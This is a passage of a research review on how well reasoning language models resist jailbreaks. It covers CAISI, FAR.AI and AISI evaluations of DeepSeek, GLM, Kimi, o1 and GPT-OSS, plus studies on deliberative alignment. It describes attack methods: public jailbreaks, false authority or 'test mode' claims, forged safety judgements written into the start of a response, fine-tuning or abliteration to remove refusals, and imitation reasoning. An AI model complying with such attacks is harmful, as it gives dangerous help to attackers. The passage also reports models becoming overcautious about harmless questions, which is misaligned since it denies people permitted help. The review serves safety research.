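The Trump administration presented the evaluation as a victory over a rival. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that "American AI dominates". CAISI was more careful. It described the results as preliminary, wrote that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations", and declined to endorse any model, MeriTalk reported.

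Political appointees may also have affected when the public learned of the results. A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department recalled in their Just Security article that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release. The results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them.

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the evaluation a political hit piece. Hartford makes "uncensored" models, trained not to refuse requests, and so also has a stake in the argument. Hartford accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak and attributes this to lower spending on safety training, but objects that CAISI used private benchmarks, which outsiders cannot reproduce, and did not compare DeepSeek with other open models.

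The second objection is wrong, since GPT-OSS was one of the four US models. But Hartford has a point about the choice of comparison. In Cisco's audit, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B complied with 96 per cent of requests, so including a different US open-weight model might have shown a much smaller gap between countries. Hartford also called GPT-OSS-120b "hilariously easy to jailbreak", but gave no data.

The politics are a good reason to distrust general conclusions about American and Chinese AI, but a weaker reason to distrust the 94 per cent figure, because DeepSeek had itself reported that the original R1, without its filter, gave unsafe answers to 85.9 per cent of jailbreak prompts.

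### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a jailbreak from the previous model

FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026, using requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every request when the researchers asked directly, but three attacks succeeded on 98 to 100 per cent of requests in every subject. The table gives the overall rates from *Security Stress Test*.

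| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | Text the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 15 minutes | User's message |
| False claim of special authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes | User's message and system message |
| False record of a safety check | 99.6% | 150 minutes | Both messages and the start of the response |

FAR.AI did not publish the number of requests. The percentages would fit 250 requests, 50 in each of five subjects, because one failure would give 98 per cent in its subject and 99.6 per cent overall. If there were 250 requests, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the public jailbreak's perfect score is 98.5 to 100 per cent.

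V4-Pro would have received a perfect score on a test that used only direct requests. R1 had given unsafe answers to a quarter of DeepSeek's plain questions, though that set of questions was very different. DeepSeek may have made real progress on direct requests, but there is no sign of similar progress on jailbreaks.

FAR.AI described all three attacks as low-skill. This is clearly true of the public jailbreak, which someone else had already written. The other two took FAR.AI's researchers 45 and 150 minutes, and a novice might need longer. But a novice would have no reason to try them, because they worked no better than the public jailbreak.

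Like Claude Opus 4.6, V4-Pro kept nearly all its normal ability when jailbroken, in this case on biology, chemistry and coding tasks.

FAR.AI used DeepSeek's official API, so a filter could have stopped the attacks. Either DeepSeek did not run a filter like the one it had tested with R1 on V4-Pro's API, or the attacks got past it.

The third attack exploits models' tendency to continue from whatever reasoning they are given, which Peng and colleagues had measured in smaller models. V4-Pro's API let users write the start of the response, so the researchers inserted a false judgement that the request was safe. The model then continued as if the judgement were its own. A developer can prevent this on its own service by not letting customers write part of the response, but it can't stop someone who runs the weights privately from doing so.

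### What DeepSeek could have anticipated

The public jailbreak is the most important of the three for judging OpenAI's claim, because it was known before V4-Pro's release. Someone had written it for V3.2 and shared it on social media, and it worked on V4-Pro without changes.

The jailbreak was already public, so DeepSeek could have added it to its training data, or at least tried it on V4-Pro before release. FAR.AI concluded that any updates to the model's safeguards had failed to deal with this known weakness.

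The result is therefore poor evidence about unforeseeable attacks, but better evidence that a model's reasoning ability does not make up for developers' lack of preparation. V4-Pro could reason well enough to give detailed help with dangerous tasks, yet it accepted a false claim that it was running in an unrestricted test mode. If deliberation protected models even from attacks their developers had not anticipated, V4-Pro should have recognized such an old trick. A defender of the strong claim could reply that it concerns models trained to reason about written safety rules, which V4-Pro may not have been.

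V4-Pro's ordinary refusals were also easy to overcome. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the model occasionally refused cybersecurity tasks, usually ones involving reverse engineering, but complied after the testers repeated the request a few times.

### GLM-5.2 and the Kimi models

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at that time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that the model "appears potentially more robust" against jailbreaks and agent hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated.

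For the jailbreak test, CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorized purpose. It sent them to each model without a jailbreak, and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. Other AI models graded whether each response fully complied and how much relevant detail it contained.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, with or without a jailbreak. The most effective jailbreak usually made its answers less detailed, much as Souly and colleagues had found with older models.

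CAISI picked one jailbreak per model and applied it to every request, so its test, unlike OpenAI's goodness@0.1, comes close to measuring whether a universal jailbreak is already public. But the test included no newly invented attacks, so GLM-5.2's good result is evidence only about known ones.

CAISI had good reason to write "potentially", because chance can strongly affect results from only 30 requests. If a model complied with three of them, for example, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for its true compliance rate would run from 2 to 27 per cent. The comparison also sets a low bar, because it included DeepSeek V4, and FAR.AI had already found a public jailbreak that worked on V4-Pro every time.

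CAISI specified this time that it ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on its own rented servers without adding filters, as a private user would. It tested GPT-5.5 and several Claude Opus models with the filters that the public encounters. The comparison among Chinese models is therefore fair, and GLM-5.2's refusals came from the model itself. The comparison with US models reflects both the models' own refusals and the effect of filters.

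GLM-5.2 did less well on other subjects and kinds of task. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI graded those answers for compliance and detail but not for accuracy. GLM-5.2 never refused during ten tasks to develop working exploits for software flaws, although each task could run for up to 300 turns.

The exploit tasks had no openly malicious framing, which probably explains the difference. GLM-5.2 refused requests that stated a criminal purpose and complied with those that didn't, so an attacker could get its help without a jailbreak by leaving out the purpose. o3 had responded similarly to the two versions of the pyrotechnics question.

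The same problem appeared in Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack simulated networks, even without a jailbreak. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. The assessment did not test jailbreaks, so it does not measure how well Kimi K3 resists disguised requests.

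CAISI evaluated two other models on different questions. It tested Kimi K2 Thinking for capability and censorship in November 2025 and assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro for capability and cost (CAISI, 2026).

### Why developers cannot patch released weights

When a tester reports a jailbreak of a closed model, the developer can retrain the model or add a filter, and every user gets the fix. The developer of an open-weight model can do the same on its own service and in its next release, but it cannot change the copies people have already downloaded. A jailbreak that works on one of those copies will keep working indefinitely. FAR.AI pointed out that one fixed prompt can work for many different requests.

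AISI listed the other protections that closed developers have because they control access: monitoring conversations, running classifiers, banning accounts and withdrawing a model. OpenAI and Anthropic use several of these, and Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. Once weights are public, no developer can impose such measures on everyone who has them. Bengio, Hadfield-Menell and other researchers describe the same problem in a paper on 16 open technical challenges for open-weight safety. People can modify open-weight models arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly.

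Developers can add safeguards to an open-weight model, but these don't stop someone who downloads the original model to misuse it. A company that runs such a model for its customers can add a filter, as DeepSeek recommended for R1. Hartford advised developers not to rely on a model's own refusals and to check both requests and responses with a separate guard model. OpenAI noted that developers can fine-tune GPT-OSS to resist jailbreaks they encounter. Huawei and Zhejiang University made a version of R1 that, according to Huawei in Ticong's article, blocks nearly all common threats.

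### Training a model out of refusing

During safety training, a developer adjusts a model's weights until it is likely to refuse harmful requests. Someone who has the weights can use the same kind of training to make the model likely to comply again. They do not need to teach it about weapons or hacking, because it already has whatever knowledge it gained in general training.

Soon after R1's release, FAR.AI fine-tuned it and the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers fine-tune. *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports that the training removed R1's guardrails while preserving the quality of its answers. The training worked better when combined with a jailbreak, which in effect taught the model to obey that jailbreak. The researchers suspected that this concentrated the training on one weak point instead of spreading it out.

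The method also worked on closed models, so companies that sell fine-tuning face some of the same risk. These companies can inspect customers' training data, test the resulting model and withdraw it, but DeepSeek can't do any of this for a copy of R1 on someone else's computer.

Refusals can also be removed without retraining. Zhao and colleagues suppressed most of Qwen3-14B's refusals by altering its activations. CAISI calls this kind of change abliteration, and because of it treats its jailbreak results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse an open-weight model.

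Let $p_{\text{prompt}}$ be the chance that the best available jailbreak works on the released model, and $p_{\text{modified}}$ the chance that a modified copy complies. An attacker who can use either method will choose the better one, so the chance of success is

$$\max(p_{\text{prompt}},\,p_{\text{modified}}).$$

If $p_{\text{modified}}$ is 0.91, as in the Qwen experiment, safety training that cuts $p_{\text{prompt}}$ from 0.99 to 0.10 lowers the attacker's chance of success only from 0.99 to 0.91.

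Better resistance to jailbreaks still helps when the attacker cannot change the model, for example when it runs on a company's website. It may also delay people who lack the skill or hardware to modify a large model. CAISI had to rent data-centre chips just to run GLM-5.2. But once one person publishes a modified version, anyone can download it, and developers such as Hartford already publish models without refusals.

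## What could explain the differences between the cases

Without its filter, DeepSeek-R1 gave unsafe answers to most jailbreak prompts. OpenAI's o1 resisted many known jailbreaks but gave in to some new ones almost every time. Four explanations could account for such differences, and more than one may be true:

- A model needs safety rules to reason about, and DeepSeek did not teach R1 any.
- External filters, and not deliberation, stopped many of the attacks that failed.
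- Deliberation helps only against attacks that resemble something in the model's training.
- Reasoning makes harmful requests easier to recognise, but it also makes harmful answers more detailed.

### The cases side by side

| Model | Trained to reason about safety rules | External filter | Attacker and effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Yes | Unclear | OpenAI: 40 red-teamers | One success per 11 to 23 attempts |
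| o1-preview | Yes | Unclear | Cisco's team: automated search | 26% of requests, later 56% |
| o1 | Yes | Probably | DeepSeek: fixed templates | 12.1% of responses unsafe |
| o1 | Yes | Unclear | HiddenLayer: reusable prompt with minor changes | Bypassed, no rate given |
| o1 | Yes | Unclear | Kuo and colleagues: imitation reasoning, prepared by hand | 94.6% of attempts |
| GPT-OSS | Yes | Unclear | CAISI: common jailbreak | At most about 32% of requests |
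| GPT-5.5 | Probably | Yes | AISI: six hours of expert work | Universal jailbreak |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | Unclear | Cisco's team: automated search | 100% of requests |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | No | DeepSeek: fixed templates | 85.9% of responses unsafe |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | Yes | DeepSeek: fixed templates | 4.3% of responses unsafe |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Not reported | Unclear | CAISI: common jailbreak | 94% of requests |
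| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Not reported | Unclear | FAR.AI: public jailbreak, 15 minutes | 100% of requests |
| GLM-5.2 | Not reported | No | CAISI: best of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most requests |

Most of these rows differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't isolate a cause. The exception is DeepSeek's test of R1 with and without a filter, where only the filter changed.

Similar success rates can also hide different weaknesses, as Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of jailbreak research. CAISI's jailbreak of R1-0528 and the imitation reasoning that Kuo and colleagues used on o1 both succeeded about 94 per cent of the time. But CAISI used a common technique, whereas Kuo and colleagues had to prepare text for each request. A defence against one might do nothing against the other.

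### Reasoning without safety rules

If models need rules to reason about, o1 should resist attacks that defeat R1. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Really Reduce Harmfulness from Jailbreaking?*, Lu, Fan and colleagues (2025) tried the same four attacks on both, and on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models without long reasoning. The table gives the share of 520 harmful instructions from the AdvBench collection that each model answered.

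| Attack | o1-preview | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 59.2% | 69.4% | 61.9% | 64.0% |
| FFA | 18.2% | 26.4% | 90.2% | 98.0% |
| FlipAttack | 5.7% | 12.2% | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| New attack by Lu and colleagues | 99.4% | 100.0% | 94.6% | 96.2% |

The results for FFA and FlipAttack fit the explanation, since R1 answered more than 90 per cent of the instructions and o1-preview less than 20 per cent. But GPT-4o, which does not deliberate, was much closer to o1-preview than to R1. Most of the gap is therefore between the two companies' models, and OpenAI's ordinary safety training or its filters could account for it. The new attack is a bigger problem for the explanation, because o1-preview had learned the rules and still answered nearly all the instructions.

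*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found a similar pattern in open-weight models. Human-written jailbreaks succeeded on 8 per cent of 50 requests to GPT-OSS-120B and on 100 per cent of those to Qwen3-8B. The paper's own attack, which simulates an earlier conversation, succeeded on 90 and 100 per cent respectively. Llama 3.1 70B was more vulnerable on average than GPT-OSS-20B, so size alone doesn't explain the gap between GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-8B.

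Reasoning ability alone isn't enough to prevent jailbreaks. According to *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models do well on reasoning benchmarks but have high attack success rates.

### Training the same model with and without safety reasoning

A better test changes a model's safety training and keeps everything else fixed. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) did this with models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The researchers collected about 41,000 harmful requests and sorted them into eight categories, each with a written policy. R1 answered each request given the relevant policy. GPT-4o scored the results, and the researchers kept 1,000 examples that received full marks for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning. They trained the models on these examples without the policy text in the prompt, much as OpenAI does in deliberative alignment.

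As a control, they trained on the examples' answers without the reasoning. They also trained ordinary models that do not reason at length. The table shows the share of safe responses to 250 prompts from the WildJailbreak collection of jailbreaks.

| Model | Before training | Answers only | Reasoning and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 53.2% | 63.2% | 84.8% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 50.0% | 66.4% | 87.6% |
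| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 53.2% | 82.8% | 92.8% |
| Ordinary Qwen 1.5B | 60.4% | 92.8% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary Qwen 7B | 57.2% | 94.8% | 88.8% |
| Ordinary Llama 8B | 73.2% | 99.6% | 87.2% |

For the reasoning models, examples with safety reasoning added 10 to 22 points more than examples with answers alone. This is good evidence for the first explanation, and it suggests that DeepSeek could have made R1 much safer with little effort. Part of the gain may come from the format, since examples without reasoning teach a reasoning model to skip its chain of thought.

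The ordinary models, however, became safer when trained on answers alone, and one of them had the best score in the table. So a model can become resistant to these jailbreaks without learning to reason about rules. Safety reasoning seems to matter mainly for models that already reason before answering, perhaps because their answers depend heavily on the reasoning they have just written.

Wang and colleagues also compared their STAR-1 examples with 1,000 from SafeChain, an earlier set whose reasoning does not cite policies. Averaged over four safety tests, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 67.1 per cent after training on SafeChain and 93.3 per cent after training on STAR-1. Some of this advantage came from selecting better examples, because the model scored only 83.9 per cent after training on lower-rated STAR-1 examples. The training also made models too cautious. Two of them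 accepted an average of only 68.9 per cent of harmless questions that sounded alarming, but this rose to 78.1 per cent when the researchers added harmless examples.

Similar methods work on newer models. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that safety-reasoning training raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's share of safe responses on WildJailbreak from 84 to 100 per cent.

### Unsafe behaviour that survives deliberative alignment

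In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (April 2026), Pathmanathan and Huang examined what remains in a model after this kind of training. They trained six smaller models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on safety reasoning written by stronger reasoning models.

They attacked two of the trained models with a program that revises its prompt after each failure. Deliberative alignment cut the program's success rate from 88 to 68 per cent on Llama 3.2 1B, and from 68 to 18 per cent on Qwen 2.5 7B. This supports the first explanation, because safety-reasoning training helps even against an attacker who adapts. But the protection varies greatly between models and is far from complete.

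The remaining failures were often inconsistent. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to a request, a model that had failed on one attempt often gave safe responses on most of the others. To find out where the unsafe responses came from, they compared each trained model $G_{\text{FT}}$ with the same model before training, $G_{\text{base}}$. For a prompt and response with $L$ tokens in total, they measured the average difference between the two models' predictions of the next token:

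$$\overline{D}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(G_{\text{FT}}(\cdot\mid t_{<l})\,\big\|\,G_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid t_{<l})\big)$$

Here $t_{<l}$ is the text before token $l$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two models make identical predictions. Unsafe responses had lower values of $\overline{D}$, so on these the trained model's predictions were closer to those of the model before training. Comparing the two models' internal activations at the last token separated safe from unsafe responses more clearly.

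Pathmanathan and Huang used this comparison as a defence. They generated eight responses and kept the one whose activations differed most from the base model's. On three jailbreak and safety benchmarks, this reduced the attack success rate by an average of 28 to 35 per cent in relative terms, while choosing a response at random made almost no difference. For models also trained with reinforcement learning, the reduction was 22 to 48 per cent. The method also lowered accuracy by about 8 per cent on mathematics and 11 per cent on general knowledge.

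The researchers concluded that the unsafe behaviour comes from the base model. Their evidence is suggestive, but there is a simpler reading. Training taught the models to refuse, so a refusal will differ from the base model's behaviour and an unsafe answer will resemble it, whatever caused that answer. The study also used small models that learned from other models' reasoning, whereas OpenAI trained o1 on reasoning from one of its own models.

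Leftover behaviour of this kind could explain why red-teamers succeed against o1-preview after a dozen or more attempts. It doesn't explain the attack by Kuo and colleagues well, because that attack worked on o1 nearly every time.

### How much filters can explain

DeepSeek's filter stopped about 95 per cent of R1's unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts, so it provided nearly all of the protection. DeepSeek could test o1 only as a complete service, and a filter may have protected it just as much. The 12.1 per cent in the table could come from a model that complies that often and has no filter, or from one that always complies but has a filter that lets 12.1 per cent of its answers through.

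Filters can't explain all the robustness in the table, because GLM-5.2 refused most requests without a filter. The private copies that Wang and colleagues trained also had no filters, and the only change was in the training examples.

Filters are an even weaker explanation for the successful attacks on o1, because those attacks got past any filter that was running as well as the model itself. Lu and colleagues tested o1 on Microsoft's Azure service, which filters both requests and responses, and found that many more of their prompts got through after small changes in wording.

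### The Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis

*Get Rich or Die Scaling*, an October 2025 paper by McDonald, Lei and colleagues, proposed an explanation for why extra reasoning stops some attacks and not others. Its Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH) is that defences using inference-time compute "profit as the model training data better reflects the components of attacked data".

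Researchers wanted to explain a weak result in OpenAI's experiments. Zaremba and colleagues had attacked a version of o1 that accepted images, using pictures altered slightly to cause mistakes. The attack's success rate fell only from 46 per cent at first to 39 per cent at the highest level of reasoning, although reasoning had nearly eliminated several text attacks.

The argument for the hypothesis has four steps:

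1. Extra reasoning protects a model by helping it satisfy a rule, such as an instruction to ignore part of the input.
2. To satisfy the rule, the model must still be able to follow instructions while it processes the attacked input.
3. A strong attack produces input so unlike the training data that this ability breaks down, and more reasoning can't restore it.
4. If training included the components of the attack, the model can combine what it knows about them, follow the rule, and benefit from further reasoning.

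The hypothesis therefore predicts that the rich get richer. Extra compute should add the most robustness to models that are already robust.

#### The experiments on images

McDonald and colleagues compared three related models that answer questions about pictures. LLaVA-v1.5 had no adversarial training, FARE-LLaVA had light adversarial training only on the part that processes images, and Delta2-LLaVA was trained on attacked images throughout. On standard tasks with attacked images, they averaged 1.0, 20.1 and 61.5 points respectively, even though the attacks on Delta2-LLaVA altered the images more.

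In one experiment, the attacker used the model's gradients to adjust an image step by step so that the model would name the wrong shape, colour or texture. The prompt contained a correct description of the object and an instruction to trust it over the image. The researchers added compute by repeating the description up to five times. The table shows the average number of steps the attack needed, over 12 combinations of image and question. Attack size is the largest change the attack could make to any pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

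| Model | Attack size 16: no description | Attack size 16: five repeats | Attack size 64: no description | Attack size 64: five repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 18.8 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | Failed | Failed | 25.4 | 63.2 |

Against the larger attack, the repeated description made Delta2 about 2.5 times as hard to break but helped the other two models much less. FARE gained more in absolute terms against the smaller attack, which stays closer to the images FARE was trained on. Both results fit the hypothesis, but the FARE result is uncertain because the standard errors of its two averages are about 7 steps each.

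Another experiment tested whether an instruction alone is enough to stop an attack. The researchers told each model to ignore text inside an image, while an attacker altered the image to make the model repeat that text. The instruction made Delta2 much harder to attack, made little difference to FARE, and seemed to make LLaVA-v1.5 easier to attack.

Repeating a sentence in the prompt is not deliberation, so the researchers also had models reason before classifying 200 attacked images.

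| Model | Adversarial training | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA | Light | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | Heavy | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | None reported | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | None reported | 13.0% | 18.0% |

The two larger models chose from 1,000 labels and the others from 30, so only the changes are comparable. McDonald and colleagues reported that reasoning helped only FARE and Delta2, but this depends on their strict threshold for statistical significance, 0.01. The gains for LLaVA-v1.5 and Qwen had p-values of 0.042 and 0.013, so both would have been significant at the common threshold of 0.05. The robust models gained more, but the evidence that the others gained nothing is weak.

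Finally, they tested a model built on GPT-OSS-20B that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Thousands of tokens of reasoning about each image improved its accuracy significantly only after they adversarially trained its image processor. Contrary to the rich-get-richer prediction, versions trained against smaller changes gained less from reasoning, even though they were more accurate on attacked images to begin with. The researchers suggested that training had already achieved most of the possible gains.

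#### From images to text jailbreaks

The hypothesis fits several of the text cases. o1 did well against known jailbreaks, which OpenAI may have trained it on, but badly against imitation reasoning, which was new. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed against a public jailbreak, which would fit the hypothesis if DeepSeek had never trained the model on it.

But the experiments all used images, and attacks on images differ from most jailbreaks because altered pixels can prevent a model from recognising what is there. LLaVA-v1.5, for example, described an attacked picture of a bird as a person swimming. When the researchers gave LLaVA's descriptions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more reasoning did not help Claude classify the images. A model can usually read a jailbreak correctly, and the hypothesis does little to explain why R1 sometimes recognised the danger and complied anyway.

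The explanation is also hard to test on text because "components" has no clear meaning there. HiddenLayer's prompt combined a policy format, role-play and encoded text, all of which were probably in o1's training data. One could count these as familiar components, in which case reasoning should have helped, or count the combination as new, so the explanation can fit either result.

Some direct evidence comes from text. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) trained models on trick questions and found that this made them more resistant to jailbreaks in most settings. Its theory links the benefit to how much the surface changes in the training questions overlap with those in the jailbreaks, which resembles the hypothesis. However, the model that Peng and colleagues trained to recover from flawed reasoning stayed safe against most jailbreaks of unfamiliar kinds. Protection can therefore extend somewhat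 beyond the attacks used in training, although it probably weakens as new attacks differ more from them.

### The theory of opposing effects

Lu and colleagues proposed in May 2025 that reasoning makes a jailbreak less likely to succeed but more harmful when it does. They represent each topic in a response as a point $P$, with an inherent harmfulness $f(P)$ and a level of detail $h(P)$. A response $T$ with $K$ topics has total harmfulness

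$$H(T)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}f(P_k)\,h(P_k).$$

A vague answer about a dangerous topic therefore does little harm, and so does a detailed answer about a safe one.

Let $\Gamma_2$ be the content that the model considers safe to write, and $\Gamma_1$ the part of it that people would consider dangerous. For a given attack, $\mu(\Gamma)$ is the probability that the content falls in region $\Gamma$. Among the responses the model is willing to give, the dangerous share is

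$$V=\frac{\mu(\Gamma_1)}{\mu(\Gamma_2)},$$

and their expected harmfulness is $V$ multiplied by the average harmfulness of the dangerous ones.

Each step of reasoning leads the model to reject some content it had considered safe. Suppose that it rejects an amount $\Delta$, of which a share $R$ is dangerous. The new dangerous share is

$$V'=\frac{\mu(\Gamma_1)-R\Delta}{\mu(\Gamma_2)-\Delta},$$

which is smaller than $V$ whenever $R>V$. Reasoning thus reduces the dangerous share if the content it rejects is more dangerous, on average, than the content the model was willing to write before. At the same time, reasoning makes answers more detailed, which increases $h$. The total effect depends on which change is larger.

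For example, suppose that a model without reasoning would answer 100 attacks, 60 of them dangerously. With reasoning, it refuses 20 of these, including 18 of the dangerous ones. The dangerous share of answers falls from 0.60 to $42/80=0.525$. If the remaining dangerous answers become more than about 14 per cent more detailed, the average harmfulness of an answer rises. But this average excludes refusals. Over all 100 attacks, dangerous answers fall from 60 to 42, so their detail would have to rise by more than about 43 per cent for reasoning to increase total harm.

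#### How well the theory fits

The theory assumes much of what it is meant to explain. The condition $R>V$ amounts to assuming that reasoning is good at finding danger. The theory also assumes that the model can only remove content from $\Gamma_2$, so reasoning can never turn a refusal into compliance. This excludes cases in which a model argues itself into helping or an attacker supplies the argument.

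The data modestly support the first effect. In all four attacks on o1-preview and R1, the reasoning model answered slightly less often than its non-reasoning relative. Asking models to think step by step also reduced the share of requests they answered. But Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ answered 68.2 per cent of requests under FFA, compared with 7.8 per cent for its non-reasoning relative.

For the second effect, five volunteers compared 150 pairs of jailbroken answers and chose the more harmful and specific one in each. They chose o1-preview's answers over GPT-4o's by 1.73 to 1, counting draws as half, but found almost no difference between QwQ and its relative. When GPT-4 scored answers on an absolute scale, it gave the highest harm score to 71.2 per cent of o1-preview's answers to the new attack, against 87.7 per cent of GPT-4o's. These results are weak evidence for the second effect,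 but OpenAI also noticed that o1 gave more detail than GPT-4o after a successful jailbreak.

The theory is most useful for explaining why o1 can look better or worse than GPT-4o depending on whether a test counts refusals or measures harm. It can't explain why R1 complied so much more often than o1, because both models reason at length.

### Changing only the amount of reasoning

Some open-weight models let users turn reasoning on or off without changing the weights. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two modes in four sizes of Qwen3, judging only the final answers. With reasoning on, the share of unsafe answers rose at every size, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points. The increase was statistically significant for the three smaller models but not for the largest, Qwen3-8B.

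*The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2025) reports a similar effect with jailbreaks. Yang tested the same four model sizes with four automated attacks on two sets of requests. Reasoning raised the success rate in 29 of 32 comparisons and lowered it in two. The results for one attack are almost identical on both sets of requests, so Yang may have reported one set's results twice, but without that attack, 25 of 28 comparisons still show an increase. Yang's judges also seem to have read both the reasoning and the answer, which would count some attacks as successful when only the reasoning was harmful.

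*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared fast and slow thinking in ten models. It found that slow thinking tended to make models less safe for plain requests but consistently helped against attacks that write the beginning of the model's response. On AdvBench, switching GPT-OSS-120B from slow to fast thinking raised the attack success rate from 0 to 35.2 per cent.

Wu and colleagues found that the effect of longer reasoning also depends on the task. QwQ-32B ignored about 35 per cent of instructions hidden in its input when its reasoning was limited to 100 tokens, and about 75 per cent when the limit was 16,000. The prompts included an explicit rule against following such instructions. Longer reasoning made little difference on harmful requests, where the prompt contained no such rule.

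The table gives failure rates for the same weights with less and more reasoning, so lower is safer.

| Model | Test | Less or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Harmful requests (Latif and colleagues) | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | GCG, an automated attack, on HarmBench (Yang) | 13.0% | 26.0% |
| QwQ-32B | Hidden instructions (Wu and colleagues) | About 65% | About 25% |
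| GPT-OSS-120B | AdvBench (*What Matters For Safety Alignment?*) | 35.2% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Attacks over several turns (Conley and Chang) | 88.3% | 43.5% |

These results favour the first explanation. More reasoning helped GPT-OSS, which had learned safety rules, and QwQ, which had a rule in its prompt. It did not help Qwen3 in the two tests without an explicit rule. The result for Grok is harder to interpret without knowing how xAI trained it. The increases for Qwen3 are also evidence against the theory of opposing effects, which predicts that reasoning makes a model refuse more often.

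#### Does the reasoning change the decision?

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested whether reasoning affects a model's decision or only rationalizes it. They trained a simple classifier on the model's activations at the first token of the chain of thought. The classifier predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal, with a balanced accuracy of 76 to 88 per cent across the four models tested.

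They then cut chains of thought short at different points and sampled eight answers from each point. They measured disagreement as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of answers that were refusals. This is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. After only a fifth of the reasoning, the average disagreement was below 0.2. For a single chain of thought, a value of 0.2 means that about 95 per cent of the answers agree.

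An early decision can still be right, since many requests are obviously harmful or harmless. But turning reasoning on changed the usual decision for at most 30 per cent of requests, and no model improved on both harmful and harmless ones. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more. This again fits the first explanation, but GPT-OSS-20B also became more cautious about harmless requests, so reasoning did not simply make it better at distinguishing them from harmful ones.

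#### Attacks aimed at the reasoning itself

Even for GPT-OSS, more reasoning doesn't help against every attack. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) tested three attacks on the model's reasoning at low, medium and high effort. Two succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time at every level. The third succeeded less often, but its success rate also changed little with effort. Zhao and colleagues had found similarly little change for GPT-5-mini. A model's knowledge of the rules offers little protection if an attacker can control how it reasons about them.

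*D-REX* (2025) found that models with longer chains of thought were easier to jailbreak, but comparisons within each model suggested that length was not the primary cause. Models that reason for longer also differ in their training, so an effect of training can look like an effect of length when different models are compared.

### Cases that fit several explanations

CAISI's comparison of R1-0528 with GPT-OSS can't separate the first explanation from the third, because OpenAI trained GPT-OSS to reason about safety rules and may also have trained it on jailbreaks like the one CAISI used. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's failure is equally ambiguous, because its training may have lacked safety rules, examples of the public jailbreak, or both.

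HiddenLayer's attack on o1 worked even though the model had learned safety rules. The prompt may have been too different from o1's training data, or o1 may have mistaken the forged policy for a genuine instruction. Distinguishing between these explanations would require seeing o1's full chain of thought and knowing what OpenAI trained it on.

AISI attacked GPT-5.5 and its safeguards together, so its universal jailbreak can't separate the first explanation from the second.
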